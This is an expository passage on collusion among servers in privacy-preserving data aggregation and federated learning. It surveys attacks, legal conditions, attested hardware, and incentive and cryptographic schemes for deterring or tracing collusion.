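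The protocol (DAP) has exactly two servers, called Aggregators, and a Collector that receives the total. One Aggregator is the Leader and the other is the Helper. Devices send both shares to the Leader, but encrypt the Helper's share so that the Leader can't read it. The draft provides privacy "only if at least one Aggregator honestly follows the protocol". If one does, an attacker who controls the other Aggregator, the Collector and some of the devices learns nothing about the remaining devices beyond the total. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that two servers can break this guarantee by accident as well as on purpose.

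The draft also says that operators should avoid sharing a supplier. If both servers kept unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage company, that company could put the answers back together. This is the closest the draft comes to a rule on who may run the servers, but it isn't binding, because the draft uses capitals for its formal requirements and recommendations and this "should" is in lower case. The draft contains no test of ownership and no audit. It mentions that an app could show users the details of a measurement, so that they can decide whether they trust the two operators.

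The total can also reveal information about individuals when the servers don't collude. The Leader or Collector can submit many invented answers, subtract them from the total and learn about the few real ones. The draft has the servers enforce a minimum number of answers but lets each deployment choose that number. As an optional remedy, each server can add its own random noise, which provides differential privacy even if the other server is malicious.

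### Separate clouds and separate countries

Li and Zhang use two decision-tree servers that never communicate with each other. They suggest running one on Amazon's cloud and the other on Microsoft's, which they think makes collusion unlikely. The two companies have different owners and administrators, and a thief would have to break into both. But both are American, so the US government could order each to hand over its secret shares.

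European regulators have addressed this problem directly. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries whose authorities could gain access to it more freely than European law allows. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, listed technical measures that can make such a transfer acceptable in its Recommendations 01/2020, and adopted the final version in June 2021. One measure is to split the data among independent processors. The Board accepts this on the following conditions, closely paraphrased:

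1. The exporter splits the personal data into two or more parts, and nobody can interpret any one part or attribute it to a specific person without additional information.
2. Each part goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction.
3. If the processors compute on the data jointly, for example by secure multi-party computation, none of them learns anything it did not already have.
4. The algorithm for the joint computation is secure against active adversaries.
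5. The exporter has established, by a thorough analysis, that nobody could attribute the parts to an identified or identifiable person. The analysis must allow for cross-referencing with any information that the authorities of the recipient countries may be expected to possess and use.
6. There is no evidence of collaboration between the public authorities of the processors' countries that would give them access to all the parts and let them reconstruct and exploit the data in clear form, in circumstances where this would not respect the essence of people's fundamental rights and freedoms. The authorities of either country should also not have the power to access the data held in both.

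The fourth condition rules out any protocol proven secure only against honest-but-curious servers, because an active adversary is a malicious one. The Board asks for stronger security than most machine learning research provides, including most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed.

The last condition probably rules out two independently owned American clouds, even if one kept its shares in Ireland and the other in Japan, because American law can make a provider hand over data it stores abroad. The condition is also hard to check because intelligence services don't publish what they share, so an exporter that finds no evidence of collaboration still can't rule it out.

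All six conditions concern how the data is split and what governments can access. None addresses two processors voluntarily pooling the data. To prevent that, the Board relies on the processors' independence and on the contracts that European law requires.

### Replacing the second operator with a chip

Google has recently turned to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer where the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner can't simply read it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the exact software running inside, a process called attestation. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that uses such chips from AMD and Intel to compute statistics. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend it to training in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, and Google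 now uses it for the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard.

1. Google publishes the training program, and fingerprints of the software that runs it, in a public log.
2. A phone checks that the log contains the program and the software of the service that manages the encryption keys. It then encrypts its data, attaches a policy naming the permitted program, and uploads both.
3. The key service, which also runs in protected environments, gives the decryption key only to a machine whose chip attests that it is running the permitted software.
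4. That machine trains the model, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the noisy result.

The software also limits what the operator can do with a restart. Suppose a program releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. If it could resume from an earlier round, the operator could make it release round 200's model again with fresh noise, then average the copies to remove some of the noise.

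The phones now do much less work. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new one collected data from 17.8 million in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and by one standard measure, its privacy loss was a third of the loss for the model it was meant to replace. People typed as quickly with it as before.

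But phones now send their training data, encrypted, to Google's computers. Under the older system, each phone sent a gradient, which secure aggregation hid in a sum. If the hardware fails to protect the data, Google's insiders could see much more than the older server received.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data privately, describes a shift in trust from the server's operator to the hardware and the auditable code. Trusting the hardware requires another non-collusion assumption. If a chip maker gave an operator its signing keys, the operator could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, so the user has to believe that AMD or Intel isn't working with Google.

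The operator also has the chips in its own building. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Google employees identified side channels (indirect signals that a program gives off as it runs) that an insider could use to get around the differential privacy and recover sensitive inputs. They note that nobody outside verifies the machines that host the protected environments. Daly and colleagues add that the operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. The operator can also load extra settings while the program runs, and because the log doesn't show them, an auditor has to work out from the published code that they can't weaken the guarantee.

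Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so they add cryptography to the hardware. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can decrypt only the sum, and small committees of phones hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt it. No individual's numbers are readable, even inside the protected environment. So far the method handles only sums, which are enough for statistics about Android's safety features but not for the keyboard system's general programs.

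| Design | What a user has to believe | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, as in DAP | At least one keeps its shares to itself, and no supplier, thief or government gets both | Who the operators are, who owns them and where they are |
| Attested hardware (Daly and colleagues) | The machine's owner can't break or observe the chip, the chip maker doesn't help it, and the published code is sound | The log, the code and the attestations |
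| Attested hardware and encrypted sums (Gascón and Raykova) | The hardware holds or, if it fails, too few committee phones collude with the operator to unlock individual data | The log, the code and the attestations |

An ordinary phone user can't check any of this personally. With two operators, the user has to judge two organisations, which people have some practice in doing. With attested hardware, the user relies on experts to read the code and keep testing the chips, but those experts have something definite to examine, which a promise between two companies doesn't offer.

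### What evidence of non-collusion would look like

No record of a protocol's messages can show that the parties didn't collude, because two servers that follow the protocol and pool their files a week later send the same messages as two that never do. Let $T$ be the transcript, the list of all those messages, and let $D$ be any test that looks at $T$ and answers "collusion" or "no collusion". Then

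$$\Pr[D(T) = \text{collusion} \mid \text{they pool afterwards}] = \Pr[D(T) = \text{collusion} \mid \text{they never do}].$$

A test that wrongly accuses 1% of honest pairs will therefore catch exactly 1% of colluding ones. W3C's *Questions about Collusion*, a 2022 discussion on measuring data privately, mentions designs with covert security, but these detect only parties that depart from the protocol.

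Evidence therefore has to come from outside the protocol, and each kind of pooling requires different evidence. To check for common ownership, the hospitals could look at company registers and at who sits on both boards. To assess the risk of theft, they could ask which suppliers hold data for both servers and whether any administrator can log in to both. For compulsion, they would need a lawyer's opinion on each country's powers, along the lines of the European Board's sixth condition. Contracts could give the hospitals the right to inspect access logs, preferably kept by an outside firm, because an operator that wanted to hide a copy could edit its own logs.

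An agreement to collude is the hardest case to investigate, because two willing parties can avoid leaving a record. The best available evidence against one would be that neither operator's staff can get at the shares. Each operator could hold its shares in attested hardware running published code that never exports them. An outsider could then check what the software can do without having to judge its owners' intentions. The operators would still have to be separate, but a single employee could no longer copy out the shares.

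Such evidence also has to stay true for as long as both sets of shares exist. The hospitals may check who owns the two organisations when they sign, but if the hosting company keeps backups for ten years, the hospitals would have to check again each time either organisation changes hands.

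## How the assumptions fail and how collusion can be deterred

The honest-but-curious assumption covers what a party does once everyone has agreed on the protocol. In federated learning, the organisation that runs the server usually also designs the model, and some designs leak far more than others.

### A server that chooses a leakier model

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It adds a list of numbers, called a positional embedding, to each patch to mark its position in the image. Participants who fine-tune such a model with low-rank adaptation normally train only small added matrices and the last layer, so the positional embeddings stay fixed.

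The server's reconstruction is harder when all patches pass through the same weights. The gradient for those weights adds up contributions from the whole picture, so a picture with its patches in the wrong places can give almost the same gradient as the real one. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, a team at the Indian Institute of Science found that attacks often returned such jumbled pictures. The team then added trainable positional embeddings to the model's layers. Each embedding affects the loss only through the patch at its own position, so its gradient gives the server separate information about that position.

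The table shows how this changed the results of an attack that searches the output of an image generator trained on similar pictures. Scores are in decibels, and a score ten decibels higher means a squared error ten times smaller.

| Private pictures | Ordinary model | Model with extra embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One small photograph | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Batch of four small photographs | 12.1 | 21.0 |
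| One face | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| One car | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| 16 small photographs, two to eight local steps | 10.8 to 11.0 | 13.1 to 13.6 |

For a single small photograph, the typical pixel error fell from about 16% of the full range to about 5%. With several local training steps, the reconstructed pictures stayed poor. Two attacks that use no generator gained little or nothing from the extra embeddings. Strong random noise in the gradients defeated the attack on both models but also made the trained model less accurate.

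The team calls its server honest-but-curious. Servers normally define the architecture, and this one gives every participant the same model, does not interfere with local training and hides nothing in the weights. The extra embeddings also improved the model and increased computation by only 0.016%, so participants would probably accept them. But in its introduction, the team classifies attacks that modify the architecture as malicious-server attacks. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) also counts a server as malicious if it alters the architecture to extract data.

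Whether the server is honest-but-curious depends on what the parties agreed to, as with the classifiers trained to reveal a hidden trait. The formal definition does not include who chose the protocol or why. If the three hospitals approve a model with the extra embeddings and the institute runs exactly that model, the institute is honest-but-curious by definition.

That should give the hospitals little comfort, because a party that designs the protocol doesn't need to break it to learn private data. An auditor who compared the institute's software with the agreement would find nothing wrong. The choice of model wouldn't reveal the institute's motive either, since someone who cared only about accuracy might have chosen the same one. The hospitals would do better to examine the design before they agree to it, by running known reconstruction attacks on the proposed model with some of their own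 data and asking what each trainable part is for.

### Sending participants different models

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can learn one participant's update despite secure aggregation by sending participants different models in the same round.

Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C would be 3, 5 and 9. The server sends C the real model, and sends A and B altered versions that produce an update of 0 when trained. The sum is then 9, which is C's update. The attack takes one round, works with any number of participants and needs no knowledge of their data.

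The secure aggregation protocol works correctly during this attack, which would succeed even if a trusted outsider added up the updates. A security proof for a summation protocol treats the honest parties' inputs as fixed, even when the proof covers malicious servers, but in federated learning a participant computes its input from a model the server supplied, so the server has some control over that input.

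A and B could notice that their updates are all zeros and refuse to continue, but C would see nothing unusual unless it talked to them. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a harder-to-notice version that affects only two of the model's weights and reveals whether one chosen record is in the target's batch. In their tests, it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 photographs. Participants can't reliably detect it because ordinary gradients also contain many zeros, especially later in training.

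The remedy is to check that everyone received the same model. Each participant computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model, and compares it with the others' before sending anything. Three hospitals can do this over the telephone. When the participants are phones, they can usually reach each other only through the server, which could swap the hashes on the way, so they have to sign them with keys that the server can't forge.

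If the check succeeds, every update in the sum was computed from the same model, so the server can no longer suppress the updates of everyone except its target. It can still send everyone the same malicious model and might then learn that someone in the group holds a certain record, but not who. The method described earlier for hiding entries with too few contributors can also limit such attacks.

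### Parties that are not really separate

The non-collusion assumption fails if one organisation controls several parties that are counted as separate. If the research institute bought the hosting company that runs the other server, the same managers would control both sets of shares. They could combine the shares without any secret agreement, and a promise that "the two servers do not collude" would no longer involve two independent parties.

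In large systems, the organisation running the server may also control most of the participants. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) describes a "Sybil" attack, in which the server favours devices it has compromised or simulates devices that don't exist. If 999 of 1,000 participants are fake, the server can subtract their updates from the sum, as colluding participants could, and recover the real participant's update. Requiring at least 1,000 participants therefore doesn't prevent the attack.

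In ordinary schemes, the server can subtract the invented participants' noise in the same way. To prevent this, Byrd and colleagues have each participant send every other participant two masked noise terms, and the recipient secretly adds one of them to its update. The colluders then know both terms but not which one the recipient added. In a simulation with 5,000 participants, subtracting the average of the two terms barely helped the colluders.

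Byrd and colleagues put the noise that remains after everyone else colludes at $n-1$ times the usual amount, where $n$ is the number of participants. This looks too high because it adds up the sizes of the separate noise terms. Independent random terms partly cancel, so their total should grow more like the square root of their number. With 100 participants, that would give about ten times the usual noise, not 99 times.

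A large number of participants is therefore reassuring only if someone other than the server vouches that they exist. The three hospitals hardly have this problem because they know one another, but the owner of one phone among millions doesn't know the other participants.

### Thefts, court orders and old files

Thieves and courts can also bring two sets of shares together, and they can obtain each set at a different time. Suppose each of the hospitals' two servers has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the other. The chance that both are broken into in a given year is 1 in 2,500. If neither server ever deletes its shares, break-ins in different years are enough, and the chance that both servers have had one within ten years is about 1 in 30. Anyone who bought both stolen sets could then combine them.

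Similarly, an authority that obtains one server's files by court order can keep them until it has a reason, or the legal power, to demand the other server's.

The servers can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares. In the earlier example, they held 10 and 8 as shares of the number 7, modulo 11. If they agree on a random number, say 4, and one adds it while the other subtracts it, the new shares are 3 and 4, which still add up to 7. A thief who took the old 10 and later takes the new 4 gets 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and learns nothing. This works only if the servers delete the old shares, including the backups, and it doesn't protect against operators who willingly combine their current shares.

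### Why nobody would notice

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the person who shared a secret can't discover later collusion unless she can watch the colluders' channel, because the protocol's messages give no sign of it. The colluders can go on rebuilding secrets for years.

The two servers could collude by feeding their shares into a secure computation of their own that returns only the answer they want, such as the names of all patients with a certain diagnosis. Neither would have the other's shares afterwards, so a search of their disks would find no complete record.

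There appears to be no publicly documented case of operators pooling their shares in a multi-server learning system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it never happens, because few such systems have run for long with data that an outsider would pay for, and successful collusion would leave nothing to document.

### Paying whoever reports the others

If outsiders can't detect collusion, the colluders are the people most likely to reveal it. Competition authorities therefore offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to private information retrieval, in which a user fetches one entry from a database copied on several servers. No server learns which entry the user fetched, as long as the servers don't compare the queries they received.

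Every server pays a deposit. A server that has colluded can submit evidence, pay a small accusation fee and collect a reward from its partner's deposit. The servers could collude long after answering the query, so the system also holds back their fees until an agreed privacy period ends.

This simplified version for the two servers in the hospital example leaves out the fees. If they pool their shares, each gains 10. The first to report receives a reward of 5, and the other pays a fine of 40. If both try to report first, each has an even chance of succeeding. The table gives the institute's result first and the hosting company's second.

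| | Company stays silent | Company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Institute stays silent | 10, 10 | −30, 15 |
| Institute reports | 15, −30 | −7.5, −7.5 |

Whatever the company does, the institute is better off reporting: 15 beats 10, and −7.5 beats −30. The same is true for the company, so both would report. Each then expects

$$10 + \frac{5 - 40}{2} = -7.5.$$

Not colluding gives each of them 0, so neither colludes.

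If the patient records are worth more, the same rule fails. With a gain of 100 each, both would still race to report, but each would expect 100 − 17.5 = 82.5, so both collude. In general, for a gain $g$, a reward $r$ and a fine $f$, colluding doesn't pay if

$$f > 2g + r.$$

The fine must exceed 25 in the first case and 205 in the second, and the scheme's designer must know roughly what the data are worth to the colluders.

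Gong and colleagues reach a stronger result because their colluders can also cheat each other. Before either server reports, each chooses whether to send its partner the real information or junk. A server that sends junk while its partner is truthful learns the secret and can report the partner without risking a report against itself. With a gain of 100, sending junk is then worth 105 instead of 82.5. Each server therefore prefers to send junk, so neither learns anything, however valuable the secret.

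This depends on the colluders having no safe way to make the exchange. If they used a joint computation that checked both inputs before releasing the answer, sending junk would gain them nothing, and the size of the fine would matter again.

### Why two servers are the hardest case

The table describes two strangers who meet once, whereas the hospitals' two servers would work together for months. In a repeated game, two parties can learn not to report each other, because each values the gains from future collusion more than a single reward for reporting. Gong and colleagues accept that their scheme is weak in repeated games.

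The paper's remedy is to have many servers available and let the user pick two at random for each query. With 71 servers, any given pair is picked about once in 2,485 queries, so a server would lose little future collusion by reporting the other. In one of the paper's examples, roughly 71 servers are needed to keep reporting attractive when the secret is worth 25 times the reward, after the accusation fee. Two companies that store the hospitals' shares for the whole project can't rotate in this way.

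A small group also makes false accusations harder to prevent. The user knows the queries it sent, so a dishonest user with an accomplice among the servers could fake collusion and take the other server's deposit. With more servers, Gong and colleagues can set the user's fees high enough to make this fraud unprofitable. With two servers, they found no workable set of payments, because the user must pay little for the service but receive a lot if its privacy is breached.

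### Colluders who punish informers

Colluders who know the reporting rules can write their own contract to discourage reporting. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Each colluder pays a deposit into the contract, which destroys the money if anyone reports. The contract can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions.

If each server in the table above first deposits 30 in such a contract, reporting a silent partner gives 15 − 30 = −15, while staying silent gives 10, so silence becomes the better choice. Any deposit above 5 would be enough, because reporting paid only 5 more than silence without the deposit.

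The hospitals could offer a larger reward. If a sole reporter received its partner's entire fine of 40, the colluders would need to risk more than 40 each. The rule would then have to fine both servers when both report, because otherwise they could agree to report each other, share the reward and the fine evenly, and keep their gain of 10.

Kelkar and colleagues proved that a large enough retaliation deposit can defeat any reporting scheme, even if reports are anonymous and identify all the colluders. If a secret takes $t$ colluders to reveal, Kelkar and colleagues' scheme with a deposit of $D$ per party withstands retaliation deposits of up to roughly $(t-1)D$ each, and no scheme can do much better. Eleven colluders would each need to deposit about $10D$, but two would need only about $D$, so the hospitals' two servers are again the worst case.

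*A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) compares *More is Merrier*, of which Gong is the first author, with Kelkar and colleagues' scheme and one published between the two. The two earlier designs include a general method for producing evidence of collusion and allow for some parties that act maliciously even at a loss. Kelkar and colleagues mostly take the evidence as given and assume that everyone wants money, but theirs is the only design in which colluders punish informers.

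None of the three designs breaks up a group whose members trust each other completely and would never report one another. The two earlier designs can limit the size of such a group, but only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. A trade secret might lose value this way, but a list of patients' diagnoses could be worth as much to the tenth buyer as to the first.

### One leak can pay for years

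The fine also has to account for everything that one act of collusion exposes. In some systems, several parties jointly hold a key and must cooperate to decrypt the model or the combined updates. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a coalition that sells its ability to decrypt. If the key stays the same, the buyer can also read every later round.

Let $v_r$ be what the coalition can earn from round $r$, and let $\delta$ be the value today of one euro earned in the next round. For a leak in round $t$ that opens the rounds in a set $R_t$, Lin and colleagues prove that a penalty $\kappa$ deters the coalition exactly when, for every $t$,

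$$\kappa \ge \sum_{r \in R_t} \delta^{\,r-t}\, v_r.$$

In their example, each round is worth 50,000 dollars and δ is 0.95:

| What one leak opens | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One round | $50,000 |
| Four rounds | about $185,500 |
| Every later round | $1,000,000 |

If the coalition may escape detection, the expected penalty is the fine times the probability of being caught. A $500,000 fine with a 0.4 probability of detection gives an expected penalty of $200,000, which is enough to deter collusion over four rounds but only a fifth of what is needed if the key never changes. Using a new key each round is a cheaper deterrent than raising deposits because it reduces the penalty needed, and participants in federated learning under a joint key could also change keys this way.

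New keys don't protect secret-shared patient records after the parties have pooled their shares. Pooling them once reveals all 10,000 records, and next year's shares contain the same patients. Lin and colleagues also warn that their threshold is only a minimum for data meant to stay private permanently, because a leaked key exposes past data too.

The value of a leak is hard to estimate. To get a sense of scale, Lin and colleagues use data on Ethereum, a blockchain where traders profit from seeing other people's pending trades. The median profit from one type of attack was about $24, and the largest was about $20,000. A fine based on the typical case would therefore fail to deter the most profitable leaks. Kelkar and colleagues think the value is predictable for some services, such as those that hold customers' cryptocurrency, but not for others. It seems unpredictable for medical records.

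Lin and colleagues also assume that a leak becomes public and ends the coalition's part in the system. Two servers that secretly compared files would stay in the system, collect again in the next round and face no penalty until someone found out.

### Evidence that a judge would accept

All these schemes need proof that collusion happened. Dziembowski and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for the hospitals to sign every share and treat a server found with another's signed share as having colluded. The colluders can remove the signatures before exchanging shares, or use a secure computation in which neither sees the other's share. The hospitals could also frame an innocent server, since they know every share and signature.

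One secret-sharing scheme forces anyone who rebuilds the secret to compute an enormous number of hashes. One machine can do this quickly, but a joint computation between parties that don't trust each other would be far too slow, so at least one colluder ends up with proof of the collusion. It can take this proof to a judge, which can be a smart contract holding everyone's deposits. The scheme also prevents a dishonest owner of the secret from framing a server, even if all the other servers help the owner.

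The guarantee would weaken if somebody found a fast way to compute such hashes jointly. Dziembowski and colleagues also have in mind secrets such as sealed bids, which become public after a while. Patient records must stay hidden, and the servers have to train on them without reassembling them. The scheme seems a poor fit for that because it makes secrets hard to use in a joint computation, and training on shares is a joint computation.

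Traceable secret sharing addresses the risk that servers sell their shares. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine an advertisement that offers every server $100 for a disguised version of its share. The buyer supplies the method for disguising shares and a "reconstruction box", a program that recovers the secret from enough disguised shares. A traceable scheme lets the secret's owner identify at least one of the sellers and prove it to a court. To prevent the owner from framing a server, the owner and the server generate the server's share together, so that the owner never learns it.

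The owner needs both the box and the disguised shares that the servers sold. She might get them if the buyer was her agent, if the buyer later resold them, or if the police seized them. The guarantee doesn't cover colluders who run a joint protocol, and it becomes meaningless if enough servers to rebuild the secret do so among themselves. The basic construction also requires a threshold of at least four, so it can't protect shares split between two servers.

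Goyal and colleagues extend the idea to servers that compute on a client's data, which is closer to training on shares. This is harder because the servers also receive shares of every intermediate value. If only the original shares were traceable, a server could sell the intermediate ones without being caught.

Later work has found gaps in the guarantee. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) introduced stronger security and more efficient constructions, but Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that the existing schemes assume the owner gave out valid shares and the servers behave honestly. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that it is easy to build boxes for which every earlier tracing guarantee fails, and proposed stronger definitions with schemes that meet them. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot,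 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries, which could help them detect testing.

### Whom a fine can't deter

Rewards and fines deter collusion between separate parties that want money and have some at stake. They do nothing if one company owns both servers, because there is no partner to report it. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude this case because a single owner of enough shares already knows the secret. A server that invents its own participants also has no partner to report it.

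Deposits don't deter a state from ordering two operators to hand over their files. The operators might prefer losing their deposits to breaking the law, and the order might forbid them to tell anyone. Like concern for reputation, a deposit doesn't stop a thief either, and an employee who copies the shares risks the company's money rather than their own. A large deposit would at least give the company a reason to watch its employees.

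A deposit deters collusion only until the operator gets it back, but a diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of a patient's life. The hospitals would need to hold the money for as long as either server might still have the shares.

### Protocols that leave no room for secret signals

Some cryptographers have tried to prevent parties from coordinating at all while a protocol runs. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) uses the example of poker, where two players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large advantage. Banning private messages isn't enough, because players can hide signals in the random numbers that any secure protocol requires.

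Their solution has two stages:

1. Before the cards are dealt, the players fix all the random numbers they will need, partly by exchanging sealed envelopes. They can signal in this stage, but they know nothing yet that is worth signalling.
2. During the game, the players speak only in public, and each move allows exactly one valid message. Everyone can check that the message is the right one without learning the player's cards, so the protocol itself leaves no room for a hidden signal.

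Lepinski and colleagues proved that envelopes make a collusion-free version possible for any finite game in which everybody sees the players' actions. They also proved that this doesn't hold in general without the envelopes, the finite length or the public actions. For example, they give a variant of poker that has no collusion-free version because a player who exchanges cards reveals how many but not which ones. Players must also have no other way to communicate, and even a well-timed cough would break this rule.

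Training a model together doesn't fit these conditions well, because hospitals contribute private updates and their computers are on the internet. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the envelopes and physical isolation of earlier designs with public broadcasts and trusted hardware tokens. Its strong guarantee holds as long as nobody quits halfway, so the design includes a penalty that makes quitting unprofitable. The strong guarantee also requires an honest hardware maker, but ordinary security holds without one.

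Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge that players may still agree on a strategy beforehand and compare notes afterwards. In poker, comparing notes after the game reveals something about an opponent's strategy but comes too late to change the result. The hospitals' two servers, however, can wait until the protocol ends to collude, because they can recover the hospitals' private inputs by combining the shares they have already received.
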